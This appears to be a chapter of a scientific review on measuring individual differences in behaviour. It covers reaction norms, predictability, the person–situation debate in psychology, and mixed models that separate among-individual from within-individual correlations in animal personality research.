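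Elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park differed even more in how they responded to the seasons. Hertel and Niemelä (2020), in *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data*, analyzed 1,865 weekly records of how far 35 elephants walked per day in the dry and wet seasons. On average, the elephants walked about 1.5 km farther per day in the wet season, but the standard deviation of this change across individuals (the slope) was 3.6 km, and a few elephants walked less. With the dry season coded as zero, the intercept variance was 8.0, the slope variance 13.2 and the residual variance 16.5. These estimates give a repeatability (R) of about 0.33 in the dry season and 0.41 in the wet season, and a correlation of about 0.33 between the elephants' average distances in the two seasons.

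Differences between the elephants' slopes may partly reflect their surroundings. Hertel and Niemelä did not control for habitat or herd, so two elephants could respond differently to the rains because their ranges offer different food and water. The cricket's burrow raised the same problem, but here the surroundings could create apparent differences in plasticity as well as in average behavior.

With the dry season set as zero, the correlation between the elephants' intercepts and slopes was −0.47, meaning that those that walked farther in the dry season tended to increase their distance less in the wet season. This does not show that more active elephants are generally less flexible, because the correlation depends on which environment the researcher sets as zero. The same estimates, with the same line for each elephant, imply a correlation of about +0.19 if zero is halfway between the seasons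 and about +0.68 if it is the wet season. In Hertel and Niemelä's model of the whole year, where the intercept no longer refers to the dry season, average distance and seasonal change were not clearly correlated.

Even with a fixed zero point, the relationship between personality and plasticity may differ between populations of one species. In *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms*, Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues tested more than 1,000 sticklebacks of known parentage. They measured each fish's initial exploration of a new environment and how its exploration changed over the next few hours. The genetic correlation between these two measures varied among populations.

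A male great tit's social circumstances change when his mate goes from laying eggs to incubating them. Araya Ajoy (2015) reports in *Multi-level variation in labile characters* that researchers presented 365 wild birds with a dummy intruder and recorded song during both stages. The number of calls a male gave in one stage correlated at 0.58 with the number he gave in the other. The correlations were 0.51 for how closely he approached, 0.45 for the number of songs and 0.34 for whether he attacked, although the uncertainty interval for attacks included zero. None of the intervals extended above 0.72, so a male's aggressiveness in one stage predicted his aggressiveness in the other only partly.

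### Predictability

Two animals can have the same intercept and slope and still differ in how closely they keep to their lines. O'Dea, Noble and Nakagawa (2020), in *Unifying individual differences in personality, predictability, and plasticity*, treat this as a third kind of individual difference, which biologists call predictability. An animal with a small residual variance is predictable, and one with a large residual variance is not. The models above give every individual the same E. To relax this assumption, researchers add a second equation for the residual variance itself:

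ln(Eᵢ) = γ₀ + gᵢ

Here γ₀ is the population's average on the logarithmic scale, and gᵢ is individual i's difference from it. The logarithm ensures that no estimated variance is negative. Researchers fit both equations together, so they can also test whether, for example, bolder animals are less predictable.

O'Dea and colleagues tried this on 248 zebrafish, testing each fish up to 12 times, about two weeks apart. They showed the fish videos or animations of a rival, a shoal, a new object and a predator on a tablet, and tracked how long each fish stayed near the screen. They also measured how far each fish swam with nothing on the screen. The fish differed in predictability in every behavior. The differences were largest for activity, where the standard deviation of the fish's residual variances was about 1.25 times their mean. For aggression, boldness and interest in new objects, it was about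 0.6 times the mean.

Fish that were unpredictable in one behavior tended to be unpredictable in each of the others. The relationship for plasticity varied between pairs of behaviors. Fish whose sociability changed most with age also tended to change more in aggression but less in activity, and the remaining pairs showed no significant relationship. The link between predictability and personality also depended on the behavior, since more active and more sociable fish were more predictable, while more aggressive fish were less predictable.

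Models that ignored these differences in predictability gave values of R about 5–10% lower, probably because they overestimated the residual variance.

Among the elephants, the standard deviation of weekly distance around an individual's own seasonal curve ranged from about 2.25 km for the most predictable animal to about 6.7 km for the least predictable. This is a ninefold difference in variance, so a single value of E would describe neither animal well.

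Unpredictable behavior could help prey because predators can't easily anticipate it. Mitchell and colleagues tested this idea in their guppies and found no effect of living with the cichlid on predictability. They suggest that in a large population, a predator is unlikely to meet the same guppy often enough to learn its habits. The comparison may also have missed a small effect. In simulations from *A practical guide and power analysis for GLMMs*, the chance of detecting a difference in variance between treatments fell rapidly as samples and effects got smaller.

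Low predictability is hard to distinguish from unmeasured plasticity. If one fish reacts strongly to small changes in water temperature and the researcher doesn't record temperature, its reactions will look like random scatter. Araya Ajoy therefore recommends treating a difference in residual variance as a reason to look for missing influences before concluding that some individuals are inherently erratic. The least predictable elephant may be an example of unmeasured plasticity. Its walking distance increased from June to August, when most of the others walked less. The model included a separate seasonal curve for this elephant, but a simple curve may not have captured the whole pattern.

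### Whether plasticity is itself repeatable

A slope can also vary within an individual. A male great tit might adjust his aggression sharply to his mate's breeding stage one year and hardly at all the next. If researchers observe each male for only one season, the ordinary random-slope model can't detect this variation and treats that season's slope as a lasting trait of the male. The guppy data have the same limitation because each fish settled into a new tank only once. Their slopes may reflect lasting differences in how they adapt or merely their condition in those weeks.

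Araya Ajoy's solution is to measure the whole reaction norm more than once. He calls each set of tests across the environments a series, such as one male in one breeding season, and splits the slope variance into a part due to individuals and a part due to series within individuals. The repeatability of plasticity is then:

R(slope) = V₁(individual) / (V₁(individual) + V₁(series))

A value near 1 means that the same animals are the responsive ones every time. A value near 0 means that animals differ in responsiveness within any one season, but the differences don't last. Unlike a slope variance, this ratio doesn't depend on the units of x, so researchers can compare it between studies.

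He demonstrated the method on simulated data for 120 imaginary squid that release more ink when danger is high. Each squid was tested twice at low risk and twice at high risk at each of four ages. The true repeatability of the slopes was 0.5, and the full model estimated it at 0.53. The population became less responsive with age, and a model that ignored this gave 0.39 because it counted the shared decline as inconsistency within individuals. A model without the series terms counted orderly changes in plasticity as noise, which roughly doubled the residual variance from 0.31 to 0.63.

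The same model separates short-term from long-term repeatability of average behavior. In the squid data, R was 0.67 for scores from the same age and 0.32 for scores from different ages.

### How much data random slopes need

Testing each animal once in each of two environments cannot separate individual differences in slope from residual variation. In the four-fish example, this design would show a variance of 4 in each environment (2 among individuals plus 2 residual) and no correlation between environments. A population with no individual differences and a residual variance of 4 would produce the same variances and correlation. Araya Ajoy advises at least three tests per series, either one in each of three environments or two in each of two. Estimating the repeatability of plasticity also requires at least two series per animal.

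These are minimum designs, and reliable estimates need far more data. Araya Ajoy simulated studies in which each series had two tests in each of two environments, and varied the number of animals and series:

| Aim | Total observations | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of about 10% or less for most variances | 400 | more than 10 |
| Reliable intercept–slope correlation, and over 90% power to detect individual differences in slope | about 1,000 | more than 20 |
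| High precision | 2,000 | more than 50 |

Even with 2,000 observations, the error in the least precise estimate, the intercept–slope covariance among individuals, was around 30%. The amount of data required depends on the variances he assumed, and smaller differences in slope would take more data to detect. His model also needs more data than one that estimates a single slope per animal. Still, the guppy and elephant studies both had well over 1,000 observations, while most of the studies in Bell and colleagues' meta-analysis tested each animal only twice. Studies with two tests per animal could measure repeatability, but they could not have distinguished individual differences in plasticity from noise.

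## The person–situation debate and if–then signatures in humans

Decades before ecologists took up a similar problem, psychologists found that people's behavior in one situation poorly predicted their behavior in another. From the late 1960s into the 1980s, they argued over whether this undermined the idea of personality traits, a dispute known as the person–situation debate.

### Low correlations across situations

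Hartshorne and May (1928) gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in settings such as classroom tests and party games. A child's honesty in one situation correlated at only about 0.20 with that child's honesty in another. A year later Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. He collected daily records of how much each boy talked at meals, how much time the boy spent working or playing alone, and other signs of extraversion. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts that the average correlation between situations was about 0.14, which shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to change fields.

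Walter Mischel reviewed forty years of such results in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding when they compared a trait score from a questionnaire with almost anything other than another questionnaire. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, notes that Nisbett later raised the supposed ceiling to 0.40. Mischel acknowledged that questionnaires often correlate much more strongly with one another. Someone who claims to be outgoing on one questionnaire will probably say the same on the next, but this agreement doesn't show how the person behaves at a party.

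Many psychologists read the book as an attack on their field. Mischel later said that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. They had assumed that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than others in nearly every situation, and the data did not support that assumption.

### Replies from the defenders of traits

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a person's average behavior is much easier to predict than any single act. If behavior in any two of Newcomb's situations correlates at 0.14, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.77 between the boys' averages over 21 situations and their averages over 21 others of the same kind. But their averages over 21 situations should correlate at only about 0.33 with their behavior in one further situation. Mischel's ceiling and Epstein's stable averages can therefore both be correct about the same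 boys.

Larsen, in *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, examined the feelings of 42 people on 3,512 randomly sampled occasions. Single responses were seldom highly consistent, but average levels tended to be both stable over time and consistent across situations. People who were more consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be more consistent across others.

Epstein, the main advocate of averaging, argued that single items of behavior are usually too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait, but he also warned that inappropriate averaging can lose information and even reduce reliability and validity.

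Other defenders argued that a correlation of 0.40 is not small. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by Funder, shows how much it improves predictions. Suppose half of a group scores high on a trait and half of the group performs some behavior. With a correlation of 0.40, about 70% of the high scorers and 30% of the low scorers will perform it, so predictions from the trait score will be right about 70% of the time instead of 50%. The chapter also compares traits with situations, using Funder and Ozer's recalculation of results from classic experiments on attitude change, helping and obedience, which psychologists often cite as proof of the power of situations. The effects were equivalent to correlations of 0.36 to 0.42. A wider review put the typical effect in social psychology experiments at 0.21.

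These comparisons answer the claim that traits are too weak to matter, but they don't show that people are more consistent than Newcomb found. Neither does another common reply, that personality requires only a stable ranking, like that of the salamander larvae. Changes that everyone shares don't affect a correlation, so Newcomb's 0.14 means that the boys' ranking changed from one situation to another.

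Few psychologists now hold the extreme view that situations leave no room for traits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). The philosopher John Doris later revived part of the argument to challenge the idea that most people have virtues such as compassion. He distinguishes stability (reliable behavior over repeated trials of similar conditions) from consistency (reliable behavior across widely varying conditions). Doris accepts that people have stable "local" traits, such as moderation when eating at home, but doubts that most people have broad ones. In the terms used for animals, he accepts repeatability within a context but questions the correlation between contexts.

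### If–then signatures

Mischel instead treated the changes between situations as part of a person's character. Suppose one man is aggressive toward his subordinates and friendly toward his superiors, and another man does the reverse. Their average aggressiveness may be the same, but anyone who knows them could predict when each will be aggressive. Similarly, fish 2 and 3 in the earlier four-fish example have the same average boldness, but their boldness changes in opposite directions between situations.

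Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe each person by a stable set of if–then patterns, such as doing X in situation A and Y in situation B. Mischel calls this set a behavioral signature. The theory explains the signature by a network of beliefs, expectations, feelings, goals and skills. A feature of a situation, such as criticism from a partner, activates parts of the network, which activate others until the person acts. The connections stay the same while the features change, so behavior varies in a way characteristic of the person. Computer simulations of such networks produced both stable averages and stable if–then patterns, so the theory can generate the data, although other mechanisms might too.

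The best-known evidence comes from a study by Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) of 7- to 13-year-olds at a residential summer camp for children with behavior problems, particularly with aggression and self-regulation. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

Earlier researchers had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as woodworking or the dining hall. The camp researchers wanted situations that mattered to the children, so in a preliminary study they asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular campers. They then collected the conditions that people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features stood out: whether an interaction was positive or negative, and whether the other person was an adult or a child. From these the researchers chose five situations:

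- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child time out from the group's activity
- another child made friendly contact
- an adult praised the child

To test whether a child's pattern was stable, they divided the child's encounters with each situation into two samples. Within each sample, they calculated how many standard deviations the child's behavior was from the average for all children in that situation. This removes the tendency of nearly all children to be more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then correlated the child's five scores in one sample with the five in the other. This correlation ignores the child's overall level and measures only the shape of the profile. If the variation around a child's own level were only noise, the correlations would average zero.

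| Behavior | Average profile stability, all five situations | Average profile stability, three negative situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 (not significant) |

(The full profile for physical aggression was impossible to calculate because only one child was ever physically aggressive after praise.)

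Aggression and compliance had moderately stable profiles, even among the three negative situations, while the evidence for whining and prosocial talk was weaker. Child 9 and Child 28 became the standard illustration. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult warned them, but below average when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28's aggression was highest, relative to the other children's, when another child made a friendly approach. In Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure based on the study, the two have similar overall levels of verbal aggression.

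Profile stability was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. A correlation from five points has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so neither child's profile is strong evidence by itself. The argument depends on the group averages, which come from a single summer with the same companions and counselors throughout. A child who regularly insulted friendly campers may have been reacting to those particular campers, much as a cricket's readiness to flee partly reflected its burrow.

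Funder accepts that such patterns are somewhat stable but questions how much they add. He cites a study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff (2008) in which stability was around 0.80 for people's average behavior and about 0.30 for their signatures, close to the figure Mischel had once used against traits. Part of this difference is statistical, because a signature is what remains after subtracting the average and so contains proportionally more error. Funder also points out that traits have proved useful because researchers can link them to genetics, upbringing and later life outcomes, and he asks for similar evidence about signatures.

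### Large daily variation with stable averages

Fleeson, in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001), described a person's trait as the whole distribution of that person's behavior over time. In three studies lasting two to three weeks, he used experience sampling, in which people report on their behavior during ordinary life. Participants typically rate how outgoing, agreeable or conscientious their current behavior is several times a day.

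The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, yet the differences between people's averages were almost perfectly stable. Both can be true because averaging many reports evens out the variation from moment to moment. If single reports from two moments correlate at only 0.30 across people, their averages of 35 reports from one week would correlate at about 0.94 with their averages from the next.

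Fleeson also found that how much a person's behavior varied was a stable characteristic of that person, as it was for the zebrafish that differed in predictability. For extraversion, the amount of variation partly reflected how strongly the person reacted to cues in the situation, so some of the apparent scatter was plasticity. The ratings were still self-reports, but reporting current behavior requires less memory and generalization than answering a questionnaire about what one is usually like.

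### Signatures as reaction norms

An if–then signature is a behavioral reaction norm in which the environment is a list of separate situations instead of a measured quantity such as danger. We can write the behavior of individual i in situation s on occasion j as:

yᵢₛⱼ = μₛ + αᵢ + γᵢₛ + εᵢₛⱼ

The term μₛ is the population's average in that situation. The term αᵢ is the individual's overall level, which Mischel calls the elevation of the signature. The γ terms are the individual's departures from that level in particular situations, and together they form the signature's shape. The residual, εᵢₛⱼ, is the scatter between occasions. With two situations, coded 0 and 1, the random slope is the difference between an individual's two γ values.

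Let the variances of α, γ and ε be A, G and E, and suppose for illustration that they are 2, 3 and 5, with γ values that are unrelated between situations. The expected correlations are then:

| Scores compared | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two occasions in the same situation | (2 + 3) / 10 | 0.50 |
| One occasion in each of two situations | 2 / 10 | 0.20 |
| Averages of ten occasions in each of two situations | 2 / (2 + 3 + 0.5) | 0.36 |
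| Averages over two different sets of ten situations, one occasion each | 2 / (2 + 0.3 + 0.5) | 0.71 |

The second row matches the correlation that Hartshorne and May found. But a population with no signatures, in which A is 2, G is 0 and E is 8, would give the same correlation of 0.20. As with random slopes, researchers need repeated observations in each situation to tell the two populations apart. The correlation within a situation would be 0.50 in the population with signatures and 0.20 in the one without. Epstein's method of averaging over many situations shrinks both G and E, which helps researchers find A but discards the signature. Averaging repeated tests in a single situation does not shrink G, just as it does not shrink the effect of a cricket's burrow.

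Modeling behavior across a list of situations also requires more data than fitting a line. The straight-line model describes individual differences with three quantities, but a model of five situations with no simplifying assumptions needs fifteen. This helps explain why the camp study took so many hours of observation.

### The case for and against behavior alone

By recording behavior, psychologists found that people were less consistent than questionnaires had suggested. A study at Carleton College compared the two methods. Researchers repeatedly observed 63 students in classrooms, dormitories and the library, looking for signs of conscientiousness that other undergraduates had suggested. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the data, the if–then profiles of these students had an average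 stability near 0.5, while those of students who considered themselves inconsistent had almost none. The self-reports were informative, but researchers needed the records of behavior to find out what they measured.

The camp researchers, however, chose which situations to compare based on what children and staff told them, not on recorded behavior. Mischel and Shoda warn that a profile across situations that are trivial to the people in them would be unstable and meaningless. Biologists can't ask animals which situations matter to them, so they have to choose contexts by function, and the animals may respond to different distinctions.

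A purely behavioral description can also become so narrow that it explains nothing. Funder imagines a woman named Mary who is dominant at work but not at home, and who at home defers to her husband about dinner but not about money. Each added condition makes the description more accurate, but it is circular to say that Mary dominates business meetings because she tends to dominate business meetings. If we instead infer that someone is extraverted because they have many friends, we can also predict that they have high energy and like loud music, though we might be wrong. Funder thinks behavior is only an indirect indicator of personality, and he would judge a theory of personality by whether it predicts behavior in new situations. A list of if–then patterns can't do this unless researchers also know which features a new situation shares with those already observed.

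## Separating correlations among individuals from correlations within them

Suppose a researcher tests a hundred fish once each and finds that the fish that attack a rival soonest also feed soonest near a predator. This is a phenotypic correlation, the raw correlation between two measured behaviors. It could mean that some fish are consistently bolder and more aggressive than others, which would be a behavioral syndrome. It could also mean that any fish attacks and feeds sooner when it is hungry, and that some of the fish were hungry on the day of the test.

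The correlation among individuals and the correlation within them can have opposite signs. Careau and Wilson (2017), in *Detecting Performance Trade-offs Using Multivariate Mixed Models*, give the example of scientists writing conference abstracts. People make more mistakes when they hurry, so for any one writer, time spent and mistakes should be negatively correlated. But skilled writers are both quick and accurate, so across writers the correlation could be positive. With only one abstract per person, nobody could tell how much each tendency contributed to the observed correlation.

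### The decomposition

With two behaviors, the random-intercept model has two α values for each individual (its lasting differences from the average) and two ε values for each occasion (the remaining scatter). The model assumes the α values are unrelated to the ε values, so the covariance between the two behaviors is the covariance of the α values plus the covariance of the ε values.

To turn covariances into correlations, we divide by standard deviations. The standard deviation of the α values is √R times that of the scores, where R is repeatability, and the standard deviation of the ε values is √(1 − R) times that of the scores. This gives:

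r(phenotypic) = r(among) × √(R₁R₂) + r(within) × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

Suppose both behaviors have an R of 0.37, the average in Bell and colleagues' meta-analysis, and suppose their correlation is 0.6 among individuals and −0.2 within them. The among-individual part contributes 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.222 to the phenotypic correlation, and the within-individual part contributes −0.2 × 0.63 = −0.126, for a total of about 0.10. A researcher who measured each animal once would probably conclude that the behaviors were unrelated, although the population has a strong syndrome.

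The same repeatabilities can produce other misleading results:

| Among-individual correlation | Within-individual correlation | Phenotypic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The fourth row has no syndrome, but its phenotypic correlation is higher than those in the first two rows, which have a strong syndrome. In the last row, the phenotypic correlation has the opposite sign from the correlation among individuals.

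The within-individual part has more weight than the among-individual part whenever the two repeatabilities average less than 0.5, as they do for most pairs of behaviors. If both repeatabilities are 0.37, the within-individual part can contribute between −0.63 and 0.63 to the phenotypic correlation. A phenotypic correlation between −0.26 and 0.26 is then compatible with any among-individual correlation from −1 to 1. Only a phenotypic correlation above 0.63 would guarantee that the among-individual correlation is positive.

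### Why behaviors change together within an individual

Han and Dingemanse (2015), in *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality*, name two sources of within-individual correlation: plasticity that affects both behaviors, and correlated measurement error. Garamszegi, Markó and colleagues (2015), in *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations*, give the example of plasticity in response to temperature. If animals become both more aggressive and more exploratory as it gets warmer, the two behaviors will be correlated across days even if every animal has the same average level of each. Hunger could have a similar effect.

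Plasticity can also produce a negative correlation, because an animal has limited time. The more minutes of an hour a bird spends feeding, the fewer it usually has left to watch for predators.

Correlated error arises when one mistake or accident affects both scores. If an observer starts the stopwatch late, an animal will seem quicker both to emerge from shelter and to approach food. If two tests are close together, an animal frightened during the first may still be frightened in the second.

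In *Effect of Warming on Personality of Mosquitofish (Gambusia affinis) and Medaka Fish*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested 80 fish of each species three times for sociability, exploration, boldness and response to a new object. Half the fish stayed at 20 °C, and the other half were tested at 20, 25 and then 30 °C. The behaviors were positively correlated, which the abstract describes as a behavioral syndrome. But when the researchers separated the two levels, the among-individual correlations were indistinguishable from zero, and the within-individual correlations accounted for the phenotypic ones. Warming may have contributed to the within-individual correlations, since sociability, exploration and response to the new object all tended to increase with temperature. The phenotypic correlations are therefore not evidence of a syndrome, though the fish might have one too weak for three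 tests to detect.

Differences in overall condition can hide a trade-off. Careau, Agnani and colleagues (2025), in *The behaviour–performance continuum*, describe two cases. Decathletes and heptathletes who were better than their rivals at some events tended to be worse at others, presumably because different events favor different bodies. But when an athlete improved in one event, their results in the others tended to improve too, as one would expect from training or good health. Among wild white-footed mice, those with the strongest grip were generally slower sprinters, but a given mouse tended to be stronger and faster on the same occasions. The positive correlation within individuals can cancel the negative one among them, so a researcher who measured each mouse only once might find no trade-off.

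Some pairs of behaviors are correlated at one level but not the other. *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish* (2026) compared fish kept in clear water with fish kept in turbid water. In the clear-water group, activity and boldness had an among-individual correlation of −0.38 (interval −0.72 to −0.07), which is a syndrome. In the turbid-water group, aggression and boldness had a within-individual correlation of 0.26 (interval 0.10 to 0.43) but no clear among-individual correlation, so this result is not a syndrome.

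### The bivariate mixed model

To estimate the two correlations separately, researchers fit the random-intercept model to both behaviors at once:

y₁ᵢⱼ = β₁ + α₁ᵢ + ε₁ᵢⱼ
y₂ᵢⱼ = β₂ + α₂ᵢ + ε₂ᵢⱼ

This is a bivariate mixed model. It estimates each behavior's variance among individuals (A₁ and A₂) and within them (W₁ and W₂), as two separate models would. It also estimates the covariance between α₁ and α₂ and between ε₁ and ε₂. Dividing the first covariance by √(A₁A₂) gives the among-individual correlation, and dividing the second by √(W₁W₂) gives the within-individual correlation. Researchers can add fixed effects such as temperature or test number, which removes those influences from the within-individual part.

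When every animal takes the same number of tests, the calculation is the same as the earlier one for repeatability, except that you multiply a fish's distance from the average in one behavior by its distance from the average in the other, instead of squaring a single distance.

Geneticists had long used such models to separate inherited from environmental correlations. In *Quantifying individual variation in behaviour*, Dingemanse and Dochtermann (2013) explained to behavioral ecologists how to use them and plan the sampling, and argued that the models give terms such as "behavioral syndrome" a precise statistical meaning. The models can also include more than two behaviors. *Personality and metabolic scope in wild mice* (2025) fitted a single model to the animals' willingness to run, their docility and several measures from an open-field test. The number of quantities to estimate rises from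 six for two behaviors to thirty for five.

Researchers have to test both behaviors in the same individuals, and test a good number of them at least twice on each behavior. To estimate the within-individual correlation, they also have to pair the scores by testing both behaviors on the same occasion or close together. The among-individual correlation does not require pairing, so a researcher can test boldness on Mondays and aggression on Thursdays and still learn whether fish with high average boldness also have high average aggression. Spacing out the two tests even helps, because a passing state such as hunger is then less likely to affect both scores.

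Spacing does not help with states that last for the whole study. If each cricket stays at one burrow throughout, the model's estimate of the among-individual correlation will include any effect of the burrow on the two behaviors, so pseudo-repeatability is a problem for correlations too.

*Integrating Personality Research and Animal Contest Theory* (2011) was an early use of the approach. The researchers repeatedly tested male green swordtails, a small freshwater fish, in front of a mirror and in staged contests with real opponents. Males' average levels of behavior were correlated both within each kind of test and between the two. All the behaviors were signs of aggression, so the result supports a single underlying tendency to be aggressive, not a link between aggression and behavior in other functional contexts.

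The main drawback is imprecision. Suppose the researcher in the example with an among-individual correlation of 0.6 tests 30 fish three times for each behavior. A standard large-sample approximation gives the estimated correlation a standard error of about 0.27, so the 95% interval would run from just above zero to the maximum of 1. Spreading the same number of tests over 45 fish, with two tests each, would raise the standard error to about 0.31. Testing 100 fish three times would reduce it to about 0.15. As Hertel and Niemelä point out, more individuals or more tests per individual improve precision, but good precision is hard to reach when repeatability is low.

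Published intervals for among-individual correlations can be very wide. *Disparate behavioral types in wild and reared juveniles of gilthead seabream* (2023) used bivariate models on several pairs of behaviors and reported one correlation of 0.58 with an interval from −0.58 to 0.93. That interval is compatible with a strong syndrome, no syndrome, or a fairly strong one in the opposite direction.

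### Correlations between predicted values

Many researchers have tried to avoid the bivariate model by fitting a separate random-intercept model to each behavior. Each model predicts an α for every individual, called a best linear unbiased predictor (BLUP). The researchers then correlate the BLUPs for the two behaviors as if they were ordinary data.

A predicted value is the individual's average difference from the population, shrunk toward zero because part of that difference is probably chance. In the first four-fish example, where R was 0.25, fish 1 averaged 3 points below the population over two tests. The reliability of that average is 0.40, so the predicted value for fish 1 is 0.40 × −3 = −1.2. Its standard error is about 1.3, so the fish might really be close to average.

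Houslay and Wilson (2017), in *Avoiding the misuse of BLUP in behavioural ecology*, criticize the second step because it ignores this error. Treating uncertain predictions as exact tends to make confidence intervals too narrow and P values too small. In their worked example, correlating the predicted values gave a P value of 0.0019, while a bivariate model of the same data gave 0.12, with a confidence interval that included zero. They list more than 30 papers that used predicted values this way after a prominent warning in 2010, including some that acknowledged the problem.

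Predicted values from separate models also retain some of the within-individual correlation. If every animal takes the same number of tests, the predicted values are the animals' averages multiplied by a constant, so they have the same correlation as the averages. Averaging three paired tests reduces the within-individual covariance only to a third. For the population with correlations of 0.6 among individuals and −0.2 within them, the predicted values would correlate at about 0.31. For the population with no syndrome and a within-individual correlation of 0.5, they would correlate at about 0.18, which would be statistically significant in a large enough study.

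Houslay and Wilson consider predicted values suitable for identifying the boldest animals in a sample, for instance to choose subjects for an experiment. They object only when researchers use these values to test a claim about the population.

A bivariate model can include a variable measured only once per animal, such as the number of offspring it produced in its lifetime. With one measurement per animal, the model cannot separate lasting differences among animals from temporary variation within them, so the researcher has to decide how to treat the variance. Treating all of it as among-individual makes sense for a lifetime total, which has only one value per animal, but less sense for a single boldness test, because the animal might have behaved differently the next day.

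Researchers can make a similar mistake with principal component analysis, which combines several correlated measurements into a few summary scores. They often run it on raw behavioral scores and then check whether the first summary score is repeatable. Houslay and Wilson point out that this score already mixes variation among individuals with variation within them. To describe how individuals differ, they recommend first estimating the among-individual variances and covariances, then applying principal component analysis to those estimates.

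### The individual gambit

Evolutionary biologists often assume that correlations between measured traits (phenotypic correlations) are a workable guide to the underlying genetic correlations, which are much harder to estimate. They call this assumption the phenotypic gambit. The individual gambit is the analogous assumption that phenotypic correlations are a workable guide to among-individual correlations. In most early work on behavioral syndromes, researchers relied on the individual gambit, usually without saying so.

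In *Defining behavioural syndromes and the role of 'syndrome deviation'*, Dingemanse, Dochtermann and Nakagawa (2012) rejected the gambit. They insisted that only a nonzero among-individual correlation is a syndrome, so researchers should estimate it directly. Their argument follows from the definition, and even biologists who defended phenotypic correlations mostly accepted the distinction. Biologists disagreed about whether they could separate the two levels in practice and how much they would lose by not doing so.

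One argument for the gambit is that the scatter around an individual's average might be mostly random. If so, the within-individual correlation is close to zero, and the phenotypic correlation has the same sign as the among-individual one but is weaker. With both repeatabilities at 0.37, it would be 37% as strong. A positive phenotypic correlation would then be good evidence of a positive syndrome, but it would understate the syndrome's strength. It would also be harder to detect. A researcher needs about 20 animals for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but about 160 if that correlation appears in the raw scores as 0.22.

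The assumption fails if anything unmeasured affects both behaviors, which is likely in the wild because food, weather and the presence of rivals all change between tests. Researchers need repeated measurements to check the assumption, and if they have those, they can fit the bivariate model instead.

Defenders of the gambit also pointed out that the bivariate model needs more data than most field studies can collect. The standard errors above support this, since an estimate from 30 animals is too imprecise to be of much use. The phenotypic correlation can be estimated more precisely, but it mixes the among-individual and within-individual correlations. In the first example, measuring more animals once each would narrow the interval around 0.10 without moving the estimate closer to the among-individual correlation of 0.6.

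Another objection was that animals can't perform two functionally different behaviors at once. A bird cannot fight an intruder while exploring a new place, so its state may change between the two tests, which makes the within-individual correlation hard to interpret biologically. This matters less for detecting syndromes, since the among-individual correlation doesn't depend on simultaneous tests.

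Garamszegi and colleagues applied the distinction in the field, to male collared flycatchers in Hungary. They measured how long a courting male took to land on his nest-box after they attached a sheet of paper to it, how long he took to attack a caged rival, and how close a person could come before he fled. Over eight breeding seasons, the phenotypic correlation between avoidance of the paper and aggression was positive in some years and negative in others, so a researcher with one season of data could have reported either sign. The other two correlations were consistently positive.

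In five of the seasons, Garamszegi and colleagues retested about half the males, on average 2.74 times, and separated correlations among males from correlations within them. The among-individual correlation was strongest between aggression and risk-taking, so they considered this pair the most likely to form a syndrome. They concluded that several processes can produce a phenotypic correlation and that only a few of them imply a fixed syndrome. They could retest only males they had caught and marked, and shy males were harder to catch, so the retested birds were not a random sample.

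*Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes* (Brommer and Class, 2017) tested the gambit with 109 pairs of estimates from 30 studies of 22 species. Each pair consisted of a phenotypic and an among-individual correlation for the same two behaviors. On average, the phenotypic correlations were a reasonable guide to the sign and strength of the among-individual correlations, although Brommer and Class had expected the phenotypic correlations to be weaker.

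This result is surprising given the decomposition. If the within-individual correlations had been close to zero, phenotypic correlations between behaviors of ordinary repeatability would have been less than half as strong as the among-individual ones. When two behaviors are equally repeatable, their phenotypic correlation matches their among-individual correlation only if the within-individual correlation does too. So the gambit seems to have worked because behaviors that go together among individuals also tend to go together within them. Perhaps the mechanisms that link the behaviors, such as hormones that affect both boldness and aggression, vary within each animal as well as among animals. Shared measurement error could also produce part of the match.

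The agreement may also be weaker than it looks. Each pair of estimates came from the same animals, so a chance excess of fish that were both bold and aggressive would raise both estimates. In all 30 studies, researchers had repeated their tests and fitted the more demanding models, and the behaviors they measured may not be typical of those in studies that measured each animal once.

If phenotypic correlations are about right on average, a review that pools many of them from the older literature should give a fair idea of how strong syndromes usually are. Accuracy on average does not justify the gambit in a single study, because that study's estimate may still be too high or too low. Brommer and Class say explicitly that their finding does not warrant substituting the phenotypic correlation in any particular study. Houslay and Wilson accept this substitution as a fallback when researchers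 can't collect enough data to separate the levels, provided that they state the assumption.

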